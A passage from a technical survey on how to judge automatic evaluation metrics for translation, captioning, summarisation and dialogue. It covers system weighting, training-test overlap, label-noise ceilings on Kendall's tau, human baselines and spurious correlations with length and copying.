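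Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, split the MQM scores of five WMT datasets into meaning and fluency scores. The two scores disagreed about which system was better in 26% to 33% of pairs. On average, the total score ordered 96% of pairs the same way as the meaning score and 76% the same way as the fluency score. A metric that judged meaning perfectly and ignored fluency would therefore get a tau of about 0.92, and one that did the reverse would get about 0.52.

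Part of this gap is intentional, because experts consider errors of meaning more serious. The rest depends on which systems took part. To isolate this effect, Shayegh and colleagues divide the variation between systems' averages by the variation among the translations of a single system. Doubling the penalty for every meaning error would raise both in proportion and leave the ratio unchanged, so a difference in the ratio between meaning and fluency points to the choice of systems. The ratio averaged 38.5 for meaning and 7.7 for fluency, which suggests that the systems differed much more in accuracy than in fluency.

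When real translations were regrouped into artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the total score matched the fluency ranking on 82% of pairs and the meaning ranking on 62%. The regrouping did not change the human labels for any translation.

Artificial systems aren't like real ones, however. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, keep the real systems and change how much each one counts. They give system k a weight w_k, with all the weights adding up to 1, and define a balance parameter

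β = V_meaning / (V_meaning + V_fluency),

where V is the weighted variance of the systems' scores for that aspect. At β = 0.5 the systems differ equally in both. The weighted variance equals the sum of squared differences over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of its two systems' weights, so β measures how much each aspect separates the pairs that a meta-metric compares.

Many sets of weights can give the same β. Shayegh and Kazemi choose the one with the smallest Σw², which is the closest to equal weights. Suppose three systems have lost 0, 4 and 1 points for meaning and 0, 1 and 3 for fluency. With equal weights, β is 0.65. The method brings it to 0.5 by lowering the weight of the second system, which mostly makes errors of meaning, and the weights become about 0.40, 0.17 and 0.43. The effective number of systems, 1/Σw², falls from 3 to about 2.7. Whatever the weights, β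 stays within the range of its values for single pairs, here 0.10 to 0.94. They apply the weights to soft pairwise accuracy, but the same pair weights would work for tau.

Testing such a method is difficult because nobody knows how much a real metric depends on meaning or fluency. They solved this by altering real metrics by known amounts, in three ways:

- Adding a growing share of the total human score, which should make the metric better.
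- Adding the human meaning score and subtracting the fluency score, which pushes the metric towards meaning.
- Removing a growing part of each system's score that the human scores don't explain, which should also make the metric better.

They then counted how often the weighted meta-evaluation ordered neighbouring versions of the same metric correctly. Across 11 WMT datasets, a higher β consistently led it to rank versions that leaned towards meaning higher. It still ordered the improved versions correctly about as often as before, as long as the effective number of systems stayed high. The artificial systems of 2025 did worse in at least one of these two respects. The tests show that β works as a control, but they can't show which value is right, because the altered metrics use the same human scores as the meta-evaluation.

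The ranking of several versions of MetricX and xCOMET changed with β on the 2023 Chinese–English data but hardly changed on the 2024 English–German data. A given β doesn't mean the same thing in two datasets, and even with β fixed, rankings of metrics still depended on the choice of systems. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that users write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, decide which they prefer in each pair, and adjust β until the meta-evaluation favours metrics that agree with their choices.

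### Test data that the metric has already seen

A trained metric can also get a high tau by memorizing test samples that were in its training data. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this overlap in Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of human ratings of image captions. Researchers had built the collections one after another from overlapping images and trained a different metric on each. By matching images pixel by pixel and captions word by word, Zhang and colleagues found that 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set were also in the Spica training set, and 50.2% were in the Nebula training set. The human scores were duplicated too, and 96.7% of the image–caption pairs shared with Spica had exactly the same average rating in both sets.

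The Spica overlap is only 32% when counted by image–caption pair. It is larger when counted by sample, because Polaris and Spica store each rating as a separate sample and the duplicated pairs are those that many people rated. Tau is computed over samples, so the sample-based figure is the relevant one.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues retrained two metrics with and without the duplicates, three times each. Pearl, a metric trained on Spica, had a tau of 0.613 on the Polaris test set with the duplicates and 0.576 without them. Having less training data does not seem to explain the drop, because the gain from the duplicates was 0.064 on test samples that were in the training data and only 0.012 on those with unseen images. The gain also remained when they removed a similar amount of other data. The gap on the duplicated samples grew with each pass through the training data, from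 0.025 to 0.104, while the gap on the other samples hardly changed.

For DENEB, the metric trained on Nebula, the effect was below 0.01. Nebula stores each pair once, whereas Spica repeats a duplicated pair 6.4 times on average, so Pearl had more chances to memorise it. The effect also depends on the type of model. On the same Spica duplicates, a simple linear model gained 0.021 and a small neural network 0.084. Measuring how much an overlap in the data inflates a published tau therefore requires retraining. The papers that introduced these metrics tested them on data with almost no overlap, so their main results still hold. The duplicates affect comparisons across collections, for instance when a later paper tests an older metric on a new test set.

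Memorisation explains about 0.04 of Pearl's tau of 0.61. A much larger part comes from easy samples, as with the five bad systems. About a quarter of the Polaris test samples have the lowest of the five possible scores, mostly because the caption doesn't match the image at all. Zhang and colleagues show that τ-c splits exactly into two terms:

τ-c = w₁ × (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ × (τ-c among samples above the lowest score).

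AUC is the chance that the metric gives a higher score to a random sample from above the lowest human score than to a random sample at that score. Guessing gives 0.5. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on how many samples have each human score, and for Polaris they are about 0.46 and 0.54. Recent metrics have an AUC of about 0.96, so the first term contributes about 0.42 to tau. A metric could reach a tau of about 0.42 by spotting mismatched captions and guessing about the others. The first term accounts for about 70% of tau for the best metric on Polaris, and for nearly all of it on Flickr8k-CF, an older test set in which 88% of samples have the lowest score.

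CLIP-S, which measures how well a caption matches an image without using reference captions, has a higher tau than a simple version of BLEU on all samples in the three recent collections, but a lower tau on the samples above the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise reporting tau for both sets of samples, and ranking a trained metric only if its training data contain none of the test samples. When they ranked 33 metrics this way, general vision-language models that had never trained on these ratings came first on all three recent test sets. A linear model on top of existing image and text features did at least as well as Polos (the metric trained on Polaris), DENEB and Pearl.

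## When does a low tau understate a metric's quality?

Errors in the human labels can give even a perfect metric a low tau, because a pair that the metric ranks correctly counts against it if the raters got that pair wrong. Weak systems and duplicated test data, by contrast, raise tau.

### How noise in the labels lowers tau

Suppose each label is the output's true quality plus a random error. The reliability of the labels, R, is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. It is also the correlation to expect between the labels of two equally good panels of raters. The random errors widen the spread of the labels but don't move with the metric's scores, so they shrink Pearson's correlation by a known amount, which the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

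observed r = true r × √R.

Here, true r is the correlation between the metric and true quality. It is 1 for a perfect metric, so the highest expected correlation for any metric is √R, unless its errors resemble the raters'. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling and a way to estimate it from the ratings. R is the share of the variance in the items' average ratings that remains after subtracting the part due to disagreement among raters. If disagreement accounts for 30% of the variance, R is 0.7 and the ceiling is √0.7, or about 0.84. When Cumlin split the raters of 4,974 speech clips into two halves, the method predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the halves, and the actual correlation was 0.801. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

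If metric scores and labels are jointly normally distributed, Pearson's correlation converts to tau:

τ = (2/π) arcsin r.

The formula comes from counting pairs. If two normal variables have correlation r = cos θ, the chance that a pair is discordant is θ/180°. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8°, so 14.4% of pairs are discordant, accuracy is 85.6% and tau is 0.71.

Suppose the human labels have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation falls to 0.9 × √0.5 = 0.64, and tau falls to 0.44, although the metric is the same. The table gives the expected tau for this metric, for a perfect one, and for a second panel of raters as reliable as the first.

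| Reliability of the labels | Perfect metric | Metric with true r = 0.9 | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Averaging labels from more raters reduces the noise that lowers tau. If one rater's labels have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three raters' labels has a reliability of 0.75, and the metric's tau rises from 0.44 to 0.57. Label noise lowers tau much more for single outputs than for system averages.

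Researchers can also reverse the calculation. A tau of 0.44 corresponds to r = sin(π × 0.44/2) = 0.64, and dividing by √0.5 gives back 0.9. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements computed by models, notes that this correction assumes that the noise averages to zero for every item, that the errors of the two measures are independent, and that no single round of measurement shifts every item's score. The correction also gives absurd results when the reliability is close to zero, because it divides by a tiny, uncertain number. In one of the paper's examples, which compares two scores for training images, the corrected correlation was outside the possible range of −1 to 1 for 70 of 100 image classes.

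*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' ratings on occupational tasks with workers' ratings, which are noisy. When the workers were split at random into two halves, the halves' average scores for each occupation correlated at only 0.049. That implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full set and a ceiling of about 0.30 for any model's correlation with the labels. The paper's interval for the 0.049 runs from 0.010 to 0.087, so the ceiling could be from about 0.14 to 0.40. With labels this noisy, a correlation of 0.2 could come from a mediocre metric or an excellent one.

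### When the conversion to tau fails

The formula for the observed r holds for any distribution, but the conversion to tau requires the two lists of scores to be jointly normal, or to become so under some order-preserving change of scale.

Quality scores often fail even this weaker condition. When half the pairs of translations have equal MQM labels, no rescaling can turn the labels into a smooth curve, and the result depends on how the variant of tau treats ties. Clusters of systems also cause problems. In the earlier example of ten good systems and one very bad one, the formula would convert Pearson's correlation of 0.69 to a tau of 0.48, but the expected tau was 0.18. Noise can also differ between outputs, for instance when raters agree about terrible translations but not about decent ones. The conversion therefore gives a rough idea of how much noise could matter, but it shouldn't be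 used to publish a "corrected" tau to two decimal places.

### When the systems are nearly equal

Reliability (R) depends on how much the outputs vary in quality as well as on the raters. Suppose the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the outputs' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, R is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and a perfect metric has an expected tau of 0.80. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, R is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the same metric has an expected tau of 0.30, with the same rater error.

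In the extreme case, a pair is so close in quality that raters order it at random. If raters order 40 of 100 pairs reliably and the other 60 at random, a perfect metric will agree with them on about 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, for a tau of 0.4.

The problem gets worse as translation systems improve. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, point out that minor errors increasingly separate the leading systems, and that raters agree less on minor errors than on major ones. Using an overlap score from 0 to 1, they compared the text marked in two rounds of human rating of the WMT 2023 data. The score was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors and 0.10 for identifying segments with no errors.

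Cumlin shows how to separate this effect from a metric's own weakness, using the speech quality metric DNSMOS Pro and 2,500 speech clips with five ratings each. The last column gives the metric's Pearson correlation divided by the ceiling.

| Clips | Metric's correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Clean recordings | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

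Clean recordings probably sound much alike, which would explain their lower ceiling. The lower ceiling accounts for only part of the metric's drop. The metric also makes its own errors, which matter more when the clips are close in quality. A low tau among similar outputs can therefore accurately reflect the metric's quality, at least for that comparison.

A 2017 study, cited in Oliva, Correia and colleagues' 2025 survey of metrics for generated text, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, found that word-overlap metrics identified poor systems but struggled to separate medium outputs from good ones. It is hard to tell how much of this is the metrics' fault without knowing how well humans agreed on the same outputs.

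### Scoring human raters like metrics

The most direct remedy is to compute a human baseline. Researchers treat one set of human labels as the standard and score a second, independent set against it, as if it were a metric. A metric's tau of 0.35 looks less poor if the second set of human labels gets 0.33.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, did this for seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024. For each test set, they used one set of MQM labels as the standard and other MQM sets, or ratings collected in other ways, as human baselines. WMT divides each test set among several raters, so the same person may have contributed to two sets of labels, which would raise the agreement between them and inflate the human baseline. They therefore assigned raters to separate groups and used an optimisation program to find the largest subset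 of segments that every group had covered.

The table shows the tie-aware accuracy, in percent, of the best human baseline and the best metric on each test set.

| Test set | Segments | Best human | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 681 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 895 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| 2022 English–German | 583 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1,065 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
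| 2023 English–German | 145 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 687 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 449 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

Humans were clearly ahead in 2020, and metrics were ahead in 2023 and 2024. The largest lead, in 2024, was over a single baseline that used ESA instead of MQM. The four-point lead on the 2023 English–German data comes from only 145 segments. When Proietti and colleagues left out three human baselines that covered few segments, the test set grew to 376 segments and the lead shrank to about two points (62.2 against 60.0).

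They still do not conclude that metrics have reached human parity. One reason is that calibrated accuracy favours decimal scores, while human scores come in steps. The humans did better at ranking whole systems, as measured by soft pairwise accuracy, and often shared the top group with the best metrics. The human rounds of 2023 also did better under PDP.

The human labels may also have been poor. On the 145 segments, one set of expert MQM labels had an accuracy of 46.7%, below BLEU's 50.1%. Some of the tests may also be too easy to separate good evaluators from bad. On the English–Spanish data, a metric given only the translation, which could measure its fluency but not its accuracy, reached 66.4%, ahead of the human baseline's 63.8%. Beating humans on such a test doesn't show that a metric can replace them on harder material.

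### What a metric above the human baseline may have learned

Agreement between two human panels is a useful reference point for a metric but not an upper limit. By the attenuation formula, a metric agrees with one panel better than a second panel does whenever its true r exceeds √R. With a reliability of 0.5, that takes a true r of only 0.71, because noise in one set of labels lowers the metric's correlation, while noise in both sets lowers the correlation between panels. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about programs that grade essays. Agreement between two human graders is generally lower than the best score a program could achieve, and the gap widens as the graders become noisier.

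A less welcome possibility is that the metric has learned the habits of the raters who produced the standard. Some raters mark down every odd comma, while others accept any translation they can understand. Because each rater applies the same habits to every translation, a metric trained on that rater's earlier labels can reproduce them.

Suppose half the variance in the standard labels comes from true quality, a quarter from the habits of the raters who produced them, and a quarter from random error. A second panel with different habits, but otherwise the same, would correlate with the standard labels at 0.5, for a tau of 0.33. A metric that measures true quality perfectly would have a tau of 0.50, but one that measures quality plus the first group's habits would score higher, at 0.67.

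Proietti and colleagues raise this concern about current benchmarks and mention a metric whose developers reached exceptionally high agreement by explicitly fitting it to the raters. In their own results on the 376 English–German segments, changing the human labels reversed the order of two metrics. Against expert MQM labels, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to mark errors in the MQM style, scored 59.2%, and CometKiwi-XXL, a trained metric with decimal scores, scored 56.4%. Against 0-to-100 ratings by other raters, GEMBA-MQM scored 43.1% and CometKiwi-XXL scored 59.7%. Part of the reversal probably comes from the 0-to-100 ratings having fewer ties, which is also a difference in the labels and not in the translations.

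The choice of raters can matter even more. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had language models of different sizes rate the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which come from 16 systems and were each rated by three experts and five crowd workers. Making the model 64 times larger raised its average Pearson correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero, at 0.04 for the largest model.

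Random noise can't explain the gap, because the crowd's average ratings were quite reliable (about 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts' coherence ratings). One crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings were as useless as the model's for predicting the crowd's. The crowd's ratings varied with the article being summarised but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they couldn't have been used to rank systems.

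Anyone who had only the crowd's labels would have corrected for noise, found that tau stayed at 0.04, and dismissed the metric. High reliability shows that raters agree with one another, but they may agree about the wrong thing. Narayanan doesn't claim to know which panel is right, and the panels worked under different conditions, since the experts could see one another's first-round scores before their second round. Her result comes from one dataset and one family of models, and it is hard to know how common the problem is because few datasets have two separate groups of raters for the same outputs.

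### Does a metric hold up on new subject matter?

Developers often train metrics on WMT's past ratings and then use them on other kinds of text. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected MQM labels for biomedical translations in 11 language pairs and found that metrics trained on human ratings lost much more of their performance there than metrics without such training. In comparisons like this, however, a change in tau may come from the raters or translation systems if they also differ between domains.

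*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) kept the raters fixed within each of three language pairs and used the same six translation systems throughout. Its 18,800 error annotations cover news, which was in the metrics' training data, and two technical subjects, which were not. The metrics' performance at first seemed stable on the new subjects, with agreement on single segments of up to 0.69, but most of that stability disappeared once the study accounted for variation among the human labels. On chemistry texts the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, while humans reached 0.96.

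A metric can do worse on one subject than another even when its raw correlation is the same on both. Suppose its Pearson correlation is 0.60 on both news and chemistry, but the labels' reliability is 0.7 for news and 0.9 for chemistry. Label noise then limits the correlation to at most 0.84 for news and 0.95 for chemistry, and the metric's true correlation with quality is 0.72 for news and 0.63 for chemistry. The more reliable chemistry labels should have raised the raw correlation, so the equal figures mean the metric does worse on chemistry. Noise in the labels makes a single tau look too low, but a difference in noise between two test sets can make a metric look either better or worse than it is. Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing metrics with the agreement among human raters on each subject, which seems the right default.

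### Is the metric or the labels at fault?

Two rounds of human labels often make it possible to tell whether a low tau understates a metric's quality. Almaghout and colleagues compared four language models with human raters on WMT's 2025 data and on a private test set of 70 language pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

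The models used as metrics were clearly at fault for English into Egyptian Arabic, where their agreement with the human raters was negative although the raters agreed almost perfectly with each other (above 0.90). About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and the raters gave them zero, as instructed. The models had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores because they were accurate.

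For English into Maasai, a language with little digital text, humans agreed very little with each other or with the models, so the labels can't show whether the models were any good. For English into Hindi and Thai, the two human rounds agreed at around chance level or worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. One round of labels may therefore have been bad, and Almaghout and colleagues suggest using models to flag such rounds for review. They also warn that beating a weak human baseline doesn't make a model equal to humans.

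The low scores for African languages at WMT 2025 are harder to interpret. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested the competition's metrics on 12,768 translations in 11 language pairs, using Spearman's correlation, which is usually higher than tau on the same data. Most metrics scored below 0.4, and the average for Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, was 0.15. Each translation had only one rater, so there is no human baseline and no direct estimate of reliability.

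The metrics' results on the same labels provide an indirect one.

| Metric | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.363 | 0.405 |
| MetricX-25-Ref (best entry in the competition) | 0.490 | 0.550 |
| chrF (counts shared character sequences) | 0.506 | 0.532 |
| AfriCOMET-1.1-MTL | 0.552 | 0.599 |
| SSA-COMET-MTL | 0.630 | 0.688 |

AfriCOMET has the same architecture as COMET-22 but starts from a language model with more training on African languages. SSA-COMET adds training on human ratings from the same collection as the test set. The average rose from 0.36 to 0.63 with the same labels, so the labels can't be the main reason the weaker metrics scored low. If SSA-COMET's errors are independent of the raters', the labels' reliability is at least 0.688², or 0.47, because its Pearson correlation with them is 0.688. *SSA-COMET* (2025), which introduced the collection, reports that a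 version trained only on these ratings still averaged 0.586.

Part of SSA-COMET's advantage may come from matching the raters' habits, because it was trained on ratings collected under the same protocol, and perhaps from some of the same people. But AfriCOMET, which was not trained on ratings from this collection, also did much better than COMET-22, so the low averages seem to be due mostly to the metrics.

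The average of 0.15 for Emakhuwa leaves out AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET, so it doesn't show whether a better metric would have agreed more with the human ratings. The choice of translation systems is unlikely to explain the low average on its own, because the test set for Portuguese into Nyanja used the same four systems and reached 0.49. The metrics may know too little Emakhuwa, or the ratings may be inconsistent. Having a second rater score a few hundred of the 930 translations could show which explanation is right. If the two raters' scores correlated at 0.8, a perfect metric could reach about 0.89, so the low average would be due to the metrics. If they correlated at 0.1, even a perfect metric could be expected to reach no more than about 0.32.

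## What does it show if a metric correlates with a confound?

A metric can agree well with reliable human labels and still measure something other than quality. The usual check compares three correlations: the metric with the human labels, the suspected confound with the human labels, and the metric with the confound.

Suppose the five summaries from the first example have 120, 100, 110, 60 and 70 words.

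| Summary | Human label | Metric score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 120 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 100 |
| C | 3 | 0.8 | 110 |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | 60 |
| E | 1 | 0.4 | 70 |

The metric and length both rank the summaries A, C, B, E, D, so the tau between them is 1. Each has a tau of 0.6 with the human labels, because both put C above B and E above D, the reverse of the human order. These data can't show whether the metric adds anything to a word count or whether it relies on length, since a metric that judged content and happened to misjudge the same two pairs would give the same ranking. To show that the metric does more than track length, one would need more pairs in which the shorter summary is better, and the metric would have to rank some of them correctly.

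Quality and length can be almost inseparable in real test data. In the comparisons behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one intended to be better in 99.3% of cases. A metric that matched the intended quality on those pairs might only be measuring length.

### What the three taus say about the pairs

Let τ_MH be the tau between the metric and humans, τ_SH the tau between the suspected property and humans, and τ_MS the tau between the metric and the property. If there are no ties, these three numbers determine how many pairs fall into each of four groups.

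| Who orders the pair as humans do | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Both metric and property | (1 + τ_MH + τ_SH + τ_MS) / 4 |
| Only the metric | (1 + τ_MH − τ_SH − τ_MS) / 4 |
| Only the property | (1 + τ_SH − τ_MH − τ_MS) / 4 |
| Neither | (1 + τ_MS − τ_MH − τ_SH) / 4 |

For the five summaries, the shares are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.2. The metric agrees with the human judgements on all eight pairs where length does, and both are wrong on the other two. The same split can be made for any three taus, and it shows what the common patterns mean. The values below are invented.

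| τ_MH | τ_SH | τ_MS | Metric's accuracy where the property is right | Metric's accuracy where it misleads | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% | 78% | The property can't explain the agreement |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 65% | 67% | Humans follow the property, but the metric doesn't |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93% | 80% | The metric adds a lot to the property |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 97% | 12.5% | The metric adds almost nothing |
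| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 85% | 25% | The metric rewards something humans ignore |

A metric with taus of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 would look respectable if a paper reported only its agreement with humans. But no share can be negative, so τ_MH can't be lower than τ_SH + τ_MS − 1, which here is 0.5. Nearly all of its agreement follows from the fact that it orders outputs much as the property does. (Partial tau, a tau adjusted for a third variable, condenses the four shares into one number.)

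A high τ_MH with a low τ_MS is reassuring. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports taus of up to 0.72 between a language model's grades and human ratings, while the grades' Pearson correlation with answer length was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as the other models' but did not score higher. Length can't have produced much of the agreement, though another property might have.

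### A definition of spurious correlation

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, gave the problem a formal definition. They studied reference-free metrics, which score an output from the input alone, without a human-written reference. They call a property a spurious correlate if it correlates with human labels in the evaluation data but not in a second, carefully constructed set of test data. A metric is spuriously correlated with the property if two conditions hold:

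1. The metric correlates highly with human labels in the evaluation data, but not in the test data.
2. The metric still correlates with the property in the test data.

One example is a set of chatbot replies, half written by professionals and half ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would agree very well with human ratings of these replies, but the agreement would disappear on a set where every reply was grammatical.

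The definition needs two sets of data, so three correlations computed on one set can suggest that a property is spurious but can't confirm it. Whether a property is spurious also depends on the quality the labels are meant to capture, and the property need not be a surface feature. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that human ratings of different qualities can correlate with one another. A metric presented as a measure of relevance could therefore get its tau by measuring fluency.

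### Copied text and factual accuracy

Durmus and colleagues tested this on metrics of faithfulness, which measure whether a summary is consistent with its source article. FactCC is a neural classifier trained on artificially altered sentences to recognise unfaithful summaries. DAE checks the grammatical links between words in the summary against the article. Both metrics predate today's large language models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still relevant.

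The suspected confound was copying. A summary that copies whole passages will rarely contradict the article, so copying goes along with faithfulness. It is still a poor measure of it, because it can't separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. Two statistics describe it:

- **Coverage** is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the article.
- **Density** is the average length of the copied passage to which each word belongs.

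A ten-word summary with one copied run of six words, another of three, and one new word has a coverage of 90%. Its density is the average length of the copied run each word belongs to, counting the new word as zero, which is (6 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 0) / 10 = 4.5.

The human labels came from SummEval, the collection of summaries by 16 systems that Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) published. Durmus and colleagues used Spearman's correlation over individual summaries.

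| Metric | Correlation with humans | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density correlated with the human scores about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did. Both metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with the human scores.

SummEval already contained part of this evidence. At system level, density had a tau of 0.647 with the experts' ratings of factual consistency, so it ordered 82% of the pairs correctly. Only two of the 24 versions of automatic metrics that Fabbri and colleagues tested had a higher tau. Summary length had a tau of 0.427, higher than nine of the 24. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that most of the systems copied heavily, which favours any statistic that rises with the length of copied passages.

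### Chatbot replies

For dialogue, the suspected confounds were a reply's length and its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Neither depends on the preceding conversation, so neither measures whether the reply fits it. The table shows Spearman correlations for three metrics on three sets of conversations, with the more informative of the two properties for each metric.

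| Dataset | USL-H: humans | USL-H: length | DialogRPT: humans | DialogRPT: length | MAUDE: humans | MAUDE: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.506 | −0.033 | 0.086 | 0.303 | 0.373 |
| TopicalChat | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.117 | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| DailyDialog | 0.094 | −0.208 | 0.025 | 0.359 | −0.074 | −0.076 |

On TopicalChat, a simple combination of perplexity and length agreed with human judgements significantly better than any metric did. On the other two datasets, the best simple property roughly matched the best metric.

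Durmus and colleagues' conclusion that the metrics may be relying on these properties seems too strong for USL-H. Its correlation with length on PersonaChat is only 0.01 higher than its correlation with human judgements, and on DailyDialog it gives longer replies lower scores. A metric that consistently favoured long replies would score them higher on both datasets. Testing several properties and picking the one with the highest correlation also makes some excess over the correlation with human judgements likely by chance.

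The evidence is stronger for groundedness, which is whether a given Wikipedia passage supports a reply. USL-H had a correlation of 0.298 with the human labels and 0.515 with density. For MNLI+Adv, a metric built for this task, the correlations were 0.373 and 0.514. Coverage and density both agreed with the human labels significantly better than either metric did. Durmus and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a standard set of simple properties and report their correlations next to those of any new metric.

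### Could noisy labels produce the same pattern?

A metric can correlate more with a confound than with human judgements and still be excellent. Human labels contain random errors, which lower any correlation with them, whereas a program computes confounds such as density and length exactly.

Suppose a metric orders every pair correctly. Density orders 90% of pairs correctly and the raters order 85% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The metric then agrees with density on 90% of pairs and with the raters on 85%, so τ_MS is 0.8 and τ_MH is 0.7. By the comparison that made DAE look bad, this metric would appear to rely on density, even though it makes no mistakes.

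Looking only at pairs where density misleads doesn't help if we pick those pairs using the noisy labels. Density and the labels disagree on 22% of all pairs. This is made up of 8.5% where density is wrong and 13.5% where the raters are wrong. The perfect metric therefore agrees with the labels on only 8.5 / 22 = 39% of the pairs we picked, which is worse than chance.

How noisy would the SummEval labels have to be to explain the results for DAE? If a metric and a property are related only because both follow true quality, the correlation to expect between them is

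r_MS = r_MH × r_SH / R,

where R is the reliability of the labels. This follows from dividing each correlation with the labels by √R, as in the correction for noise, and multiplying the results. Taking density's correlation with humans as 0.38, like DAE's, the formula gives 0.76 only if R is 0.19. For FactCC, R would have to be 0.23.

The real labels were probably much better than that. After a second round of rating, the three experts in SummEval reached an agreement of 0.71 (Krippendorff's alpha), and Narayanan also found their combined ratings reliable. With R at 0.71, the expected correlation with density is about 0.20 for DAE, far below the measured 0.76. This comparison is rough because the formula is for Pearson's correlation and the 0.71 covers four qualities together. The consistency ratings may be less reliable because they are bunched near the top, with 12 of the 17 sets of outputs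 averaging above 4.8 out of 5. Even so, noise seems unlikely to account for more than a small part of the gap.

### Systems that copy little

To find data in which density could no longer help, Durmus and colleagues then took the systems with a density below 30 and an average faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5. These abstractive, faithful systems write in their own words and mostly stay accurate, and in 2022 the best summarisers were of this kind. The study measured pairwise accuracy over systems, which converts directly to tau.

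| Metric | Accuracy, all systems | Tau | Accuracy, abstractive and faithful | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 0.13 | 26.6% | −0.47 |
| Density | 81.0% | 0.62 | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 0.58 | 38.3% | −0.23 |
| DAE | 80.4% | 0.61 | 37.9% | −0.24 |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of correlations. It changes the data, as the definition requires, so it tests what happens when the shortcut is gone. It also selects systems by density and a minimum rating, not by whether density disagrees with the labels, so it avoids the problem that made the perfect metric look worse than chance. Noise in the labels would pull a good metric's accuracy towards 50%, but we wouldn't expect it to push accuracy below that.

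The group is small, however. Only nine abstractive systems in SummEval have an average rating above 4.5, which would make at most 36 pairs. With nine systems, a metric unrelated to human judgement has a tau with a standard deviation of 0.27, so −0.24 could easily be due to chance. The human order is also uncertain because the systems are close together, with seven of the nine averaging between 4.8 and 5. The result therefore can't show that DAE ranks these systems worse than chance. If the group has nine members, DAE ordered about 14 of its 36 pairs correctly and about 83 of the other 84. DAE's overall tau of 0.61 therefore came from comparisons with systems that copied a lot or made many mistakes.

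Training a metric to ignore density can help check whether the labels are to blame. Durmus and colleagues trained Electra, a neural network, on FactCC's data to predict whether a summary is faithful. They attached a second predictor that tried to recover the summary's density from the network's internal representation, and reversed its learning signal during training so that the network learned to make density hard to recover. For comparison, they trained the same network without the second predictor.

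| Metric | Accuracy, all systems | Tau | Accuracy, abstractive and faithful | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra, ordinary training | 77.9% | 0.56 | 27.7% | −0.45 |
| Electra, trained against density | 85.3% | 0.71 | 59.2% | 0.18 |

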